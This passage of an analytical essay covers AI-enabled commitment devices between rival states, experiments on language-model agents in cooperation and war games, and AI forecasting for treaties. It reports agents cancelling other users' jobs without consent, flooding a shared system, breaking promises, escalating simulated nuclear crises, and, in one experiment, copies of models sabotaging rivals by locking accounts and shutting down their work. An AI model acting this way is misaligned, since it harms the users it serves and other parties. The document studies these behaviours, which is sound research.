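Patell and Guest consider escrow one of the more promising options, but if the United States gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to break its promise. They suggest it could instead keep many of its AI chips in another country indefinitely and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. It is still unclear how many chips would be enough, and a dominant United States might take them back by force. To keep the host from destroying the chips first, the United States would have to strike the host at the same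 time as its main target.

Other mechanisms would work without a host. Weapons could be built to fire only after an enemy attack, or an American first strike could automatically cut power to key military data centres. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool, since a false alarm might disable an innocent country's defences.

Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant complained of serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But this penalty could apply only to Iran. The United States faced no automatic penalty when it left the deal in 2018, so the precedent isn't evidence that a leading power would accept one.

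The strongest guarantee would be AI that refused to help dominate other countries, whoever gave the order. Developers cannot yet make refusals reliable, and anyone with access to a model's internal numbers can remove them cheaply. Rivals would also need to know that no secret system lacked the restriction. Even a model that refused might help build a successor that didn't, or invent technology that people could use for conquest without its help. Making the restriction permanent would also be risky, because people could not correct it if they had chosen badly.

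The United States could take some weaker steps soon, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave. It could also give Congress more control over first strikes, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. That wording might not cover an AI-enabled strike, which could involve no soldiers and end much sooner.

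Steps that make promises only slightly more credible may still prevent a war if the rival is unsure what will happen. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were dominated and 20 if it fought a preventive war, so it attacks if it puts the chance of domination above 20%. It thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can make a country dominant, a 60% chance that the United States would then get that power first, and an 80% chance that the United States would abuse it. Together these imply a 24% chance of domination, so the rival attacks. If American promises lower the last figure to 60%, the chance of domination falls to 18% and the rival waits, even though it still thinks the United States would probably break its promises.

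This is the most hopeful part of Patell and Guest's argument, and it doesn't require a perfect commitment device. But they leave open how to verify claims about AI systems, how to build sensors that are hard to fool, and how several countries could make such promises together. They also think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the more drastic mechanisms today.

### Threats and the race to commit

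Patell and Guest add that a country able to bind itself may face pressure to accept unreasonable demands, because it could no longer refuse by saying that nobody would believe its promise.

The technology that makes promises binding can also make threats more believable. A state could place money in escrow that it would forfeit unless it attacked by a certain date. It could also program a weapon to retaliate automatically if a rival ignored its demands.

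If rivals adapt to commitments already in place, each has a reason to commit first. Suppose two states are dividing a gain of 10. If A binds itself to reject any share below 8, B does best to accept 2, but B would have gained more by making the same commitment first. If both make it at once, their demands total 16 and neither gets anything. Researchers call this a commitment race. It gives each side a reason to act before it has thought through the consequences. AI could make such races worse, because a change to a system's code may bind a state more firmly than a leader's word.

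This can go wrong even if neither side is greedy. A might honestly believe that it deserves 6 because it contributes more, while B believes in equal shares. If both have programmed their agents to reject anything less than what they consider fair, they demand 11 between them and the deal fails.

A negotiator can resist such demands by accepting them only some of the time. If B considers 5 fair and A demands 6, B can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. A then expects slightly less than 5, so it gains nothing by asking for more, and the two sides still usually reach a deal. But they lose about one deal in six if A sincerely thinks 6 is fair and won't back down. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a general rule for complicated negotiations.

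Another proposal is a compulsory delay. Each side would announce its commitments but could withdraw them at the end of a set period, in response to what the others had done, before they became binding. This would let rivals discover a clash while they could still avoid it. But they might race over the final decision instead, and they would have to agree on the delay before any of them had made a binding commitment.

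## Do language-model agents cooperate with one another?

In theory, players who can read each other's programs or post large enough deposits have good reason to cooperate, but rivals would be relying on language models, which may not act as the theory assumes. For AI tools to make agreement easier in the future, AI agents must keep to the agreements their users make and cooperate without letting other agents exploit them. Researchers test whether they do by having models play games for points.

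The political scientist Robert Axelrod used this method around 1980, long before language models, in tournaments where simple programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma. This is the best-known social dilemma and has the same structure as the two-rival example. A program that cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's last move did particularly well. An early test of language models, GovSim (2024), examined whether they could use a shared resource sustainably. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review later studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less, then ask what would make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents.

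### Four dilemmas and four ways out

CoopEval tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. The researchers tried every combination of models in four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2.
- In the public goods game, three players each have 1 point and can put it in a common pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point from their own contribution.
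- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who multiplies it by four and either shares the proceeds or keeps them.

Without intervention, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but it usually kept its point in the public goods game rather than contributing it.

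The researchers then added cooperation mechanisms, which change a game so that selfish players can do well by cooperating. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see what everyone had done in the last three rounds. With reputation, partners changed every round, but each player could see the other's recent record.

Under mediation, players could let a mediator with published rules decide for them. A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then safe, much as it is safe to submit Tennenholtz's program.

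Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. In CoopEval's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2 points, each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

The models wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts themselves. They voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to use the winning one. The six models made over 50,000 decisions. Tewolde and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

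| Mechanism | Average payoff across all pairings | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, showing only the partner's own games | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The large differences are surprising because Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of mechanism can support full cooperation among rational players. But the same theory allows for an outcome where everyone keeps defecting, so it can't predict which outcome a group of models will reach.

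Reputation was the least effective way to get the models to cooperate, and giving them more information about a partner's past made it slightly less effective. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. These results are discouraging for the idea that ratings will keep AI agents honest.

Contracts worked best on average, but a contract can increase the total payoff while leaving one party worse off. In the public goods game, Claude ended up with 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have kept if nobody had contributed. Qwen got 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets from full cooperation. These figures varied widely between runs.

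### What happens when successful agents spread

The last column of the table shows what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. Tewolde and colleagues calculated it with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which types of player that earn more than the population average spread and those that earn less shrink. If a type makes up a share *x* of the population and earns *f* on average, and the whole population earns *m* on average, the type's share changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *m*).

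In the two-rival example, suppose half the population always restrains and half always races. Restrainers earn an average of 1.5, racers 3, and the whole population 2.25. The restrainers' share therefore changes at a rate of 0.5 × (1.5 − 2.25), or about −0.4. Their share keeps falling until almost everyone races and earns 1, less than the restrainers earned at the start.

Repetition can reverse this. In the repeated version, copiers replace the restrainers. They restrain in the first round and then do whatever their partner did in the previous round. With an 80% chance of another round after each one, a match lasts five rounds on average. Over a match, two copiers average 15 each and two racers average 5 each. If a copier meets a racer, the copier averages 4 and the racer 9. In a population split evenly between the two, copiers average 9.5 and racers 7, so the copiers spread. But if copiers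 start with less than a seventh of the population, they meet one another too rarely and die out.

CoopEval's results follow the same pattern. Selection lowered the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.02 without a mechanism, and raised it to nearly 1 under repetition, mediation or contracts. CoopEval doesn't calculate this average for reputation, because partners change constantly, which makes it hard to assign a payoff to each pairing of models.

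### Who supplies the enforcement?

People who want early limits on AI agents fear that competition will weaken restraint. CoopEval supports that fear when agents have no way to make reliable deals. When they can make such deals, competition favours the agents that cooperate, because cooperating brings better results.

But enforcement was built into the experiment. Software made every payment that a contract required, mediators always followed their published rules, and nobody could falsify the record of past moves. Rival states would need inspectors, a trusted third party and probably very large deposits to get similar guarantees. CoopEval therefore shows that models can design and use good institutions when enforcement is guaranteed, but it doesn't show that rivals can obtain such institutions.

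Repetition is the most encouraging case because it needs no outside enforcer, although it can't deter a breach that gives one side lasting dominance.

The simulation behind the selection result only changed how common the six models were, but a real developer could train a new model to exploit the survivors. Some of the improvement also probably came from weak players disappearing. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes worked out which move was best and then chose at random to stay unpredictable. Great powers also aren't selected the way products are, because a state that does badly is still there in the next round.

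### Contracts written as code

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a harder task that required planning and bargaining at the same time. In its game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the same colour for each square they enter. One player starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points, and each leftover chip is worth 5.

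Players can promise to use their own chips for some of each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to. On average, the models failed to keep 32% of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In the most successful version, another model turned the agreement into a short piece of code listing who would pay for which squares. Once both players approved it, software made the payments, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. These contracts raised the players' joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89, where 1 is the highest possible.

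Plain-language contracts did much worse than code contracts. Under a plain-language contract, a judge model read the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players reached the goal in 79% of games with code contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with plain-language contracts.

Code contracts and plain-language contracts covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few to reach the goal. Under code contracts, the models made up the shortfall by proposing an average of three more deals per game. Under plain-language contracts they proposed only 1.4, and when they refused a deal, they nearly always gave the contract as the reason. A loose agreement may be worse than none if it makes the parties think they have done enough.

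On boards where only one player could reach the goal alone, code contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's, although the stronger player could also have gained. Without a deal, the stronger player would score 70 and the weaker player 0. If the stronger player pays for one of the weaker player's moves and the weaker player pays for two in return, they score 75 and 65. To find such a deal, the stronger player has to plan a new route across squares of the other's colour. The models often agreed to even swaps instead, which would leave the stronger player at 70.

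A state that expects to win a race similarly has little reason to sign an agreement unless its negotiators can find something the weaker side can offer in return.

Wyse and colleagues also tried contracts in which players promised each other part of their final score, and these favoured stronger players. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player would receive anything from the other, and stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average. The form of a contract can therefore affect who benefits as well as whether the players cooperate.

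### Programs that models write for each other

Program equilibrium suggests that players may also be able to cooperate without an outside enforcer if they can read one another's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can cooperate this way.

The researchers first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a random string.

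In the main experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the programs could read each other's code during play. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive whenever it helped. The cooperative agents lost some payoff to the other two types, but not much, because they often wrote defences into their programs. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

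Selection gave less encouraging results than in CoopEval. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In the other game, players collected coins on a grid and could hurt each other by taking coins of their opponent's colour. The plain payoff-maximisers drove out both other types in that game.

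After the first round, the programs also examined their opponents' code much less and increasingly responded to how the opponents had played before. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from ordinary repeated play. The programs were also short enough for both sides to read in full, which makes them far easier to predict than a large AI model.

### When everyone has their own agent

Agents can also fail to cooperate when nobody has told them to be selfish. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups where each user had their own agent with groups that shared one agent. It tested five recent models in four settings where users wanted more than a shared resource could provide.

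In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. When one Claude Opus 5 agent served everyone, it completed work worth 64% of the best possible total. With one agent per researcher, the figure was 30% if the agents could send each other messages and 7% if they couldn't.

Large teams did especially badly because most of their members did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent between four and seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same task without it, so what helped the group sometimes harmed an individual user.

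In another setting, personal assistants placed group orders or made bookings. In each case one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. In nearly every team, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often hadn't received it in time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that an agent must read all its messages before paying, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

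Simple instructions also helped in a simulated clinic, where patients' agents competed for urgent appointments. Clearer booking rules raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%, so separate agents do not necessarily do worse than a shared one.

These failures are easier to fix than a conflict of interest, but someone must have the authority to impose the fix on every agent. A clinic or a delivery company has that authority over its own booking system, but no one has it over the agents of rival states, and those states are unlikely to hand their decisions to one shared agent.

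Experiments have also produced the kind of congestion that Shahidi and colleagues predicted for digital markets. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that shared a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run they submitted 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

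### Models as rival states

Two studies put models in situations closer to international conflict. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of models repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing. From best to worst, the outcomes for each model were attacking while the other did nothing, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. Any attack ended the game, so the victim could not retaliate later.

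Four models played 320 games between them. With two players and no known end, 65% of games ended in war, nearly always in the first period. Adding a third player raised this to 81%. When the players knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. The usual explanation is that keeping the peace in the last period brings no future benefit, so both sides plan to attack then. Each side foresees this and so wants to attack one period earlier, and the same reasoning carries back to the start. An agreement between AI developers could break down in a similar way if both expected the race to end by a particular date.

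When the players could exchange public messages, the rate of war fell to 43%. The messages were not binding, so this is some evidence that reassurance can help even without enforcement.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, and at most a model reduced the level of violence.

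Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides were highly credible. If that held for real states, technology that makes threats more believable could make crises worse. Payne also found that deadlines changed which models won. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. However, every game produced a winner, which may encourage models to keep fighting when they could settle.

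### Would the results hold outside the laboratory?

Nobody loses anything when a model loses points. Project Deal used real goods, but its users were colleagues, not rivals. Models have also learned from many texts about game theory, which may be why CoopEval's models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues removed the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels, but a model could still recognise familiar payoffs. The models that always went to war when they knew which period was the last may also have been repeating a textbook argument. Chupilkin uses the games to explore theories of conflict and doesn't claim that states would act as the models did.

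CoopEval is a demanding test of its mechanisms because its agents were instructed to be selfish, so the mechanisms had to work without any goodwill. That instruction also makes the experiment a poor guide to what agents do by default, because real users give vaguer instructions and models may have preferences that nobody asked for.

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for such preferences in more realistic work. In one test, an agent had just enough time on a shared computer system to finish its jobs when a second agent arrived and needed some of it. Grok 4.3 gave up its places in the queue most readily. Across seven settings, Claude and Gemini models treated agents from their own model family better than they treated other agents. If this carries over to negotiations, a government would have reason to distrust a mediator from the same company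 as its rival's agent.

Results also change between model generations, so extrapolating from any of them is risky. In CoopEval, GPT-4o cooperated more than newer models when there was no mechanism, but it did far worse than most of them when a mediator was available. CT-Bench used models from 2025, mostly ran each board once, and paired every model only with a copy of itself.

The clearest evidence of change comes from another Anthropic experiment. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. All the models tested began sabotaging their rivals, for example by locking their accounts or running scripts that kept shutting down their work. Most conflicts between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, while 98% of those between copies of the later Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

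However, Anthropic found that its Mythos models, which were among the more capable, often locked the others out before making peace. That order would be dangerous between states, because a country that has disabled its rival's defences can't count on the rival to accept an apology.

A more informative test would set agents from different companies against each other, with real losses at stake and opportunities to cheat. ARIA's planned Arena should come closer to such a test.

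## Do better forecasts help rivals agree?

A forecast could change what rivals want, while better negotiators and inspectors help them act on what they already want. If both sides came to expect the same danger from racing, or the same winner, they might prefer a deal to a contest. But a forecast could also make a deal less likely by convincing one side that it is about to win.

### How good are AI forecasters?

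Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems, or bots, compete with ten professional forecasters. The spring 2026 questions ranged from elections and geopolitics to health and sport, and all of them had answers by May. They included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares before 15 March. Metaculus compares the professionals with a team of the ten best bots, and a score of zero means that both did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a gap far too small to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

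The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. Models overtook the general public first. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the median public forecast once ranked second, just behind the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd a year later. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some of the benchmark's questions come from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and others come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. Cassi AI's system ranked above the median superforecaster on the questions from markets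 and similar platforms.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that the benchmark gives forecasters the market price along with each market question. By August, none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had clearly beaten that price, so a system can do well on these questions by staying close to the market's estimate.

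The best bots are therefore about as good as the best people on short-term questions, and they are much cheaper. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes buying a forecast that cost $8, took five minutes and cited 212 sources. A team of human superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks.

A government deciding whether to sign a treaty wants to know how much signing would reduce the danger. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this one than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind the best superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Rivals are more likely to sign a treaty when relations are already good, so a lower risk of war after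 signing may come from those relations rather than the treaty. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing a single decision.

Forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, that year, and it had solved one by November.

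### What a shared forecast could settle

Rivals may disagree about who would win a race. Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 10, racing costs each of them 2, and each believes it has an 80% chance of winning. Each expects 6 from racing and won't accept less, but they have only 10 to divide. If both come to believe a forecast that gives A a 60% chance, A expects 4 from racing and B expects 2. Both would then accept any division that gives A at least 4 and B at least 2.

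They may also disagree about how dangerous the race is. In the two-rival example, mutual restraint gives each side 3 and a lone racer gets 5. Suppose that any racing, even by one side, has a chance *d* of causing a disaster that leaves both with −5. A lone racer then expects 5(1 − *d*) − 5*d*, or 5 − 10*d*, which is less than 3 once *d* exceeds 1/5. If A thinks the chance is 10%, it expects 4 from racing alone, so it prefers to race. If a forecast raises A's estimate to 25%, it expects only 2.5 and prefers restraint, provided that B restrains too. Once both accept the forecast, the social dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which each side needs only assurance that the other will hold back.

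### A game with a hidden threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people respond to a shared danger. They divided 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and a further €20 that they could not spend. Every chip paid each group member €0.05, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

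Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the others bought their shares, each student did best to do the same, because a student who skipped the five expensive chips would save €5 but lose a little over €15.

Other groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each student. With the usual €0.05, a student who paid €1 for an expensive chip got back €0.20, while the group as a whole got €2. Hiding the threshold had therefore turned the game back into a social dilemma, in which everyone wanted the others to buy.

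The researchers also varied whether students knew the size of the loss.

| What the students knew | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips bought | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 | 98% |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |
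| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 | 25% |

Of the 20 groups with a hidden threshold, 16 bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four reduced its probability only to between 80% and 93%. Two of the groups that knew the threshold failed, in each case because one student bought far fewer chips than promised.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. For AI, this suggests that estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be may help less than knowing what would trigger one, such as a certain degree of autonomy in systems that do AI research. Barrett (2013) explains in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the trigger is known and avoiding disaster costs much less than suffering it, the threat of disaster in effect enforces the agreement, because any country that does less than its share brings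 the disaster on itself.

### How narrow must the uncertainty be?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the range of possible thresholds while keeping the average at 150. If the range is *w* chips wide, each extra chip cuts the chance of disaster by 1/*w*, which is worth €15/*w* to the student who buys it. An expensive chip costs €1 and pays back €0.05, so it is worth buying only if 15/*w* is at least 0.95, which means the range can be at most about 15.8 chips wide.

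The students' behaviour changed sharply around that width. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of ten groups ruled out disaster, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it was between 140 and 160, no group avoided disaster. The share of students who kept their pledges was 80% with the first range, 55% with the second, and 46% with a range of 135 to 165.

States might not need such precise knowledge, because the range can be wider when more is at stake. In this game, a loss of €95 would make even the range from 100 to 200 narrow enough for cooperation. Governments that think an AI catastrophe would be far worse than restraint could, in theory, cooperate despite much greater uncertainty.

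A useful forecast may also arrive after rivals have been racing for years. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested late warnings on 240 people in groups of six. Over ten rounds, participants could pay into a common fund, and they lost 90% of their remaining money if the fund ended below a threshold. At first they knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $108 and $132. This increased cooperation and made groups less likely to miss the threshold, but not reliably. Narrowing the range only to $84–$156 did not help.

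AI forecasters are unlikely to locate a danger threshold that precisely while they keep misjudging the pace of AI progress. Cooperation was also easier in the experiments because every student in a group faced the same loss and nobody could gain by causing the disaster. Rivals are rarely in such equal positions, and a good forecast may show them how unequal they are.

### When a forecast names the loser

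A veil of uncertainty is ignorance about who will gain or lose from a rule, which can make the rule easier to accept. Suppose a limit on AI will be worth +4 to one of two states and −2 to the other, because the second would have made more use of the systems it rules out. While neither knows which it will be, each expects to gain (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so both sign. Once a forecast shows which state will lose, that state refuses, even though the limit is still worth a total of 2 to the two states.

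Even an uncertain forecast can stop the deal. A state with a chance *p* of being the winner expects 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2, from the deal, so it signs only if *p* is at least 1/3. Both states will still sign if the forecast gives them chances of 60% and 40%, but at 70% and 30%, the state with the 30% chance will refuse.

A secret forecast can do the same harm. Suppose A knows who will win and B knows that A knows. A will offer to sign only if A is the winner, so B can infer from the offer that B is the loser and will refuse. When anyone can buy a forecast for a few dollars, each side has to assume that the other has one.

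A side payment can restore the deal. If the winner pays the loser an amount *t*, the winner ends up with 4 − *t* and the loser with *t* − 2. Both gain if *t* is between 2 and 4, and a payment of 3 gives each of them 1, the same amount each expected before the forecast.

The winner must have something to offer that the loser values, such as money, access to AI systems or a concession in another dispute. The two must also agree on the amount, and the loser has reason to claim that it will lose 3.5 from the limit instead of 2. If the winner's gains arrive over many years, the loser must trust the winner to keep compensating it after the winner has grown stronger. This is the commitment problem again, and full compensation in advance would avoid it only if the winner had enough to offer at that point.

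The states could agree before the forecast that whoever gains will pay the other 3. Neither would then know whether to argue for a high payment or a low one, which should make the amount easier to settle, but the deal would still depend on the winner paying. Signing early without any payment also leaves a reason to defect, because a state that later learns it is the loser can gain 2 by withdrawing, so only a penalty of more than 2 will keep it in.

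### What models of treaties say about learning

*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) applies this reasoning to environmental treaties. In its model, coalitions form more easily among similar countries, and countries are more alike before they learn how a problem will affect each of them. Negotiations are therefore more likely to succeed if they start early, and better scientific information can make the countries worse off overall.

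The economist Charles Kolstad published a model in 2007 in which countries negotiate while uncertain about environmental damage. Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, combined and extended this model and an earlier one by Ulph. They found that learning about the damage, whether fully or partly, usually reduces the global welfare that an agreement can achieve.

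Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in a paper also called *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, observe that later papers supported Na and Shin's conclusion. But the conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* extended Na and Shin's three-country model to any number of countries and changed one of its assumptions. In that version, whether countries negotiated before or after learning made little difference.

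New information is more likely to help rivals agree when it affects them all in the same way. Suppose each of two states would lose 2 by accepting a limit, and the limit would prevent a disaster in which each would lose 6. If the disaster has only a one-in-four chance of happening, the limit saves each state 1.5 on average, which is less than the 2 it gives up, so neither signs. If a reliable forecast could tell them whether the disaster was coming, they would sign only when it was, and each would then gain 4. That makes the forecast worth 1 to each state on average. It helps because it can change their decision without dividing them. News about who gains does less harm when winners can compensate losers.

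An AI forecaster could answer both kinds of question. Two governments might agree to ask it only about the shared danger, but neither could be sure the other had not also asked who was ahead.

### Would rivals believe the same forecaster?

A forecaster that uses only public information has to estimate how advanced a company's unreleased systems are. If each government shares its secrets with its own forecaster, the two forecasts will differ, and neither side can fully explain why without revealing those secrets. So even with better forecasting methods, much of the private information that can cause conflict stays hidden. A joint forecaster would face the same problem as a confidential auditor, since each side could choose what to show it.

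Alexander adds that governments might bias their countries' AI systems for political reasons. He suggests prediction markets as a common reference, because biased forecasters would lose money to accurate ones. But markets can only settle bets on events that people can observe, not on what would have happened without a treaty. A winning bet on a catastrophe is also worth little if nobody survives to collect. And a government might accept large losses to move a price that affects its security.

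Rivals could instead choose a forecaster by testing several on questions both sides had picked. They would have hundreds of results within months, although good scores on elections and car sales wouldn't show that the forecaster could predict a rare disaster. Averaging each side's favourite forecasts would be simpler, but it works well only if all of them are good. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer tournament, the combined forecast scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots.

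If a forecast is only a probability, a sceptical government has no reasoning to examine. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances. De Neufville forecasts professionally and works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. If two rivals could compare the reasoning behind their forecasts, they might find that they disagree about one fact, such as how quickly a follower can copy a new model, and investigate it together.

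People may still reject a forecast they dislike. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement had put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, decided that these systems were probably not good at this kind of question. This was reasonable, since AI experts have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters. But he also admitted that he had rejected the forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his views. A government with more at stake could use the same argument to reject any forecast that it would lose.

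Forecasts of this kind could also help bring about what they predict. In the stag hunt described earlier, each side holds back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If both trust a forecast that puts the chance of mutual restraint at 1%, both will race, and the forecast will look accurate. A forecast of 90% could likewise lead both to hold back. Governments that use forecasters to decide whether to negotiate should therefore ask them both how likely an agreement is and what would happen if both sides tried to reach one.

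### Could a forecast speed up the race?

Even a wrong forecast that AI will give its owner a decisive advantage could make both sides race harder. If such a forecast convinces one side that it would gain more by cheating, inspectors must catch more breaches to deter that side, even though only its belief has changed.

The danger is greater if the rival is considering a preventive war. In the example based on Patell and Guest's argument, American promises kept the rival's estimate of the chance of being dominated at 18%, just below the 20% at which it would attack. If a forecast then raises the estimated chance that AI can make a country dominant from 50% to 70%, the rival's estimate of being dominated rises to about 25%, and it attacks.

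A forecast of when the race will end could also undermine an agreement, much as knowing which period was the last undermined peace in Chupilkin's war games. These are theoretical arguments and a result about models playing for points, so they show how a forecast could speed up a race but not how likely that is.

Some forecasts would slow the race instead. If followers can catch up quickly, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, an accurate forecast would make a lead look less valuable. It would help if both sides saw the forecast. 80,000 Hours warns that groups with better forecasting tools could gain an illegitimate advantage over groups without them. It also expects the market to favour forecasts for financial trading and neglect many other subjects. Forethought wants anyone to be able to get a superforecaster-level estimate as easily as they search the web. This would reduce the advantage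 of private forecasts, but it would also make it harder for rivals to stay ignorant of who would lose from a rule.

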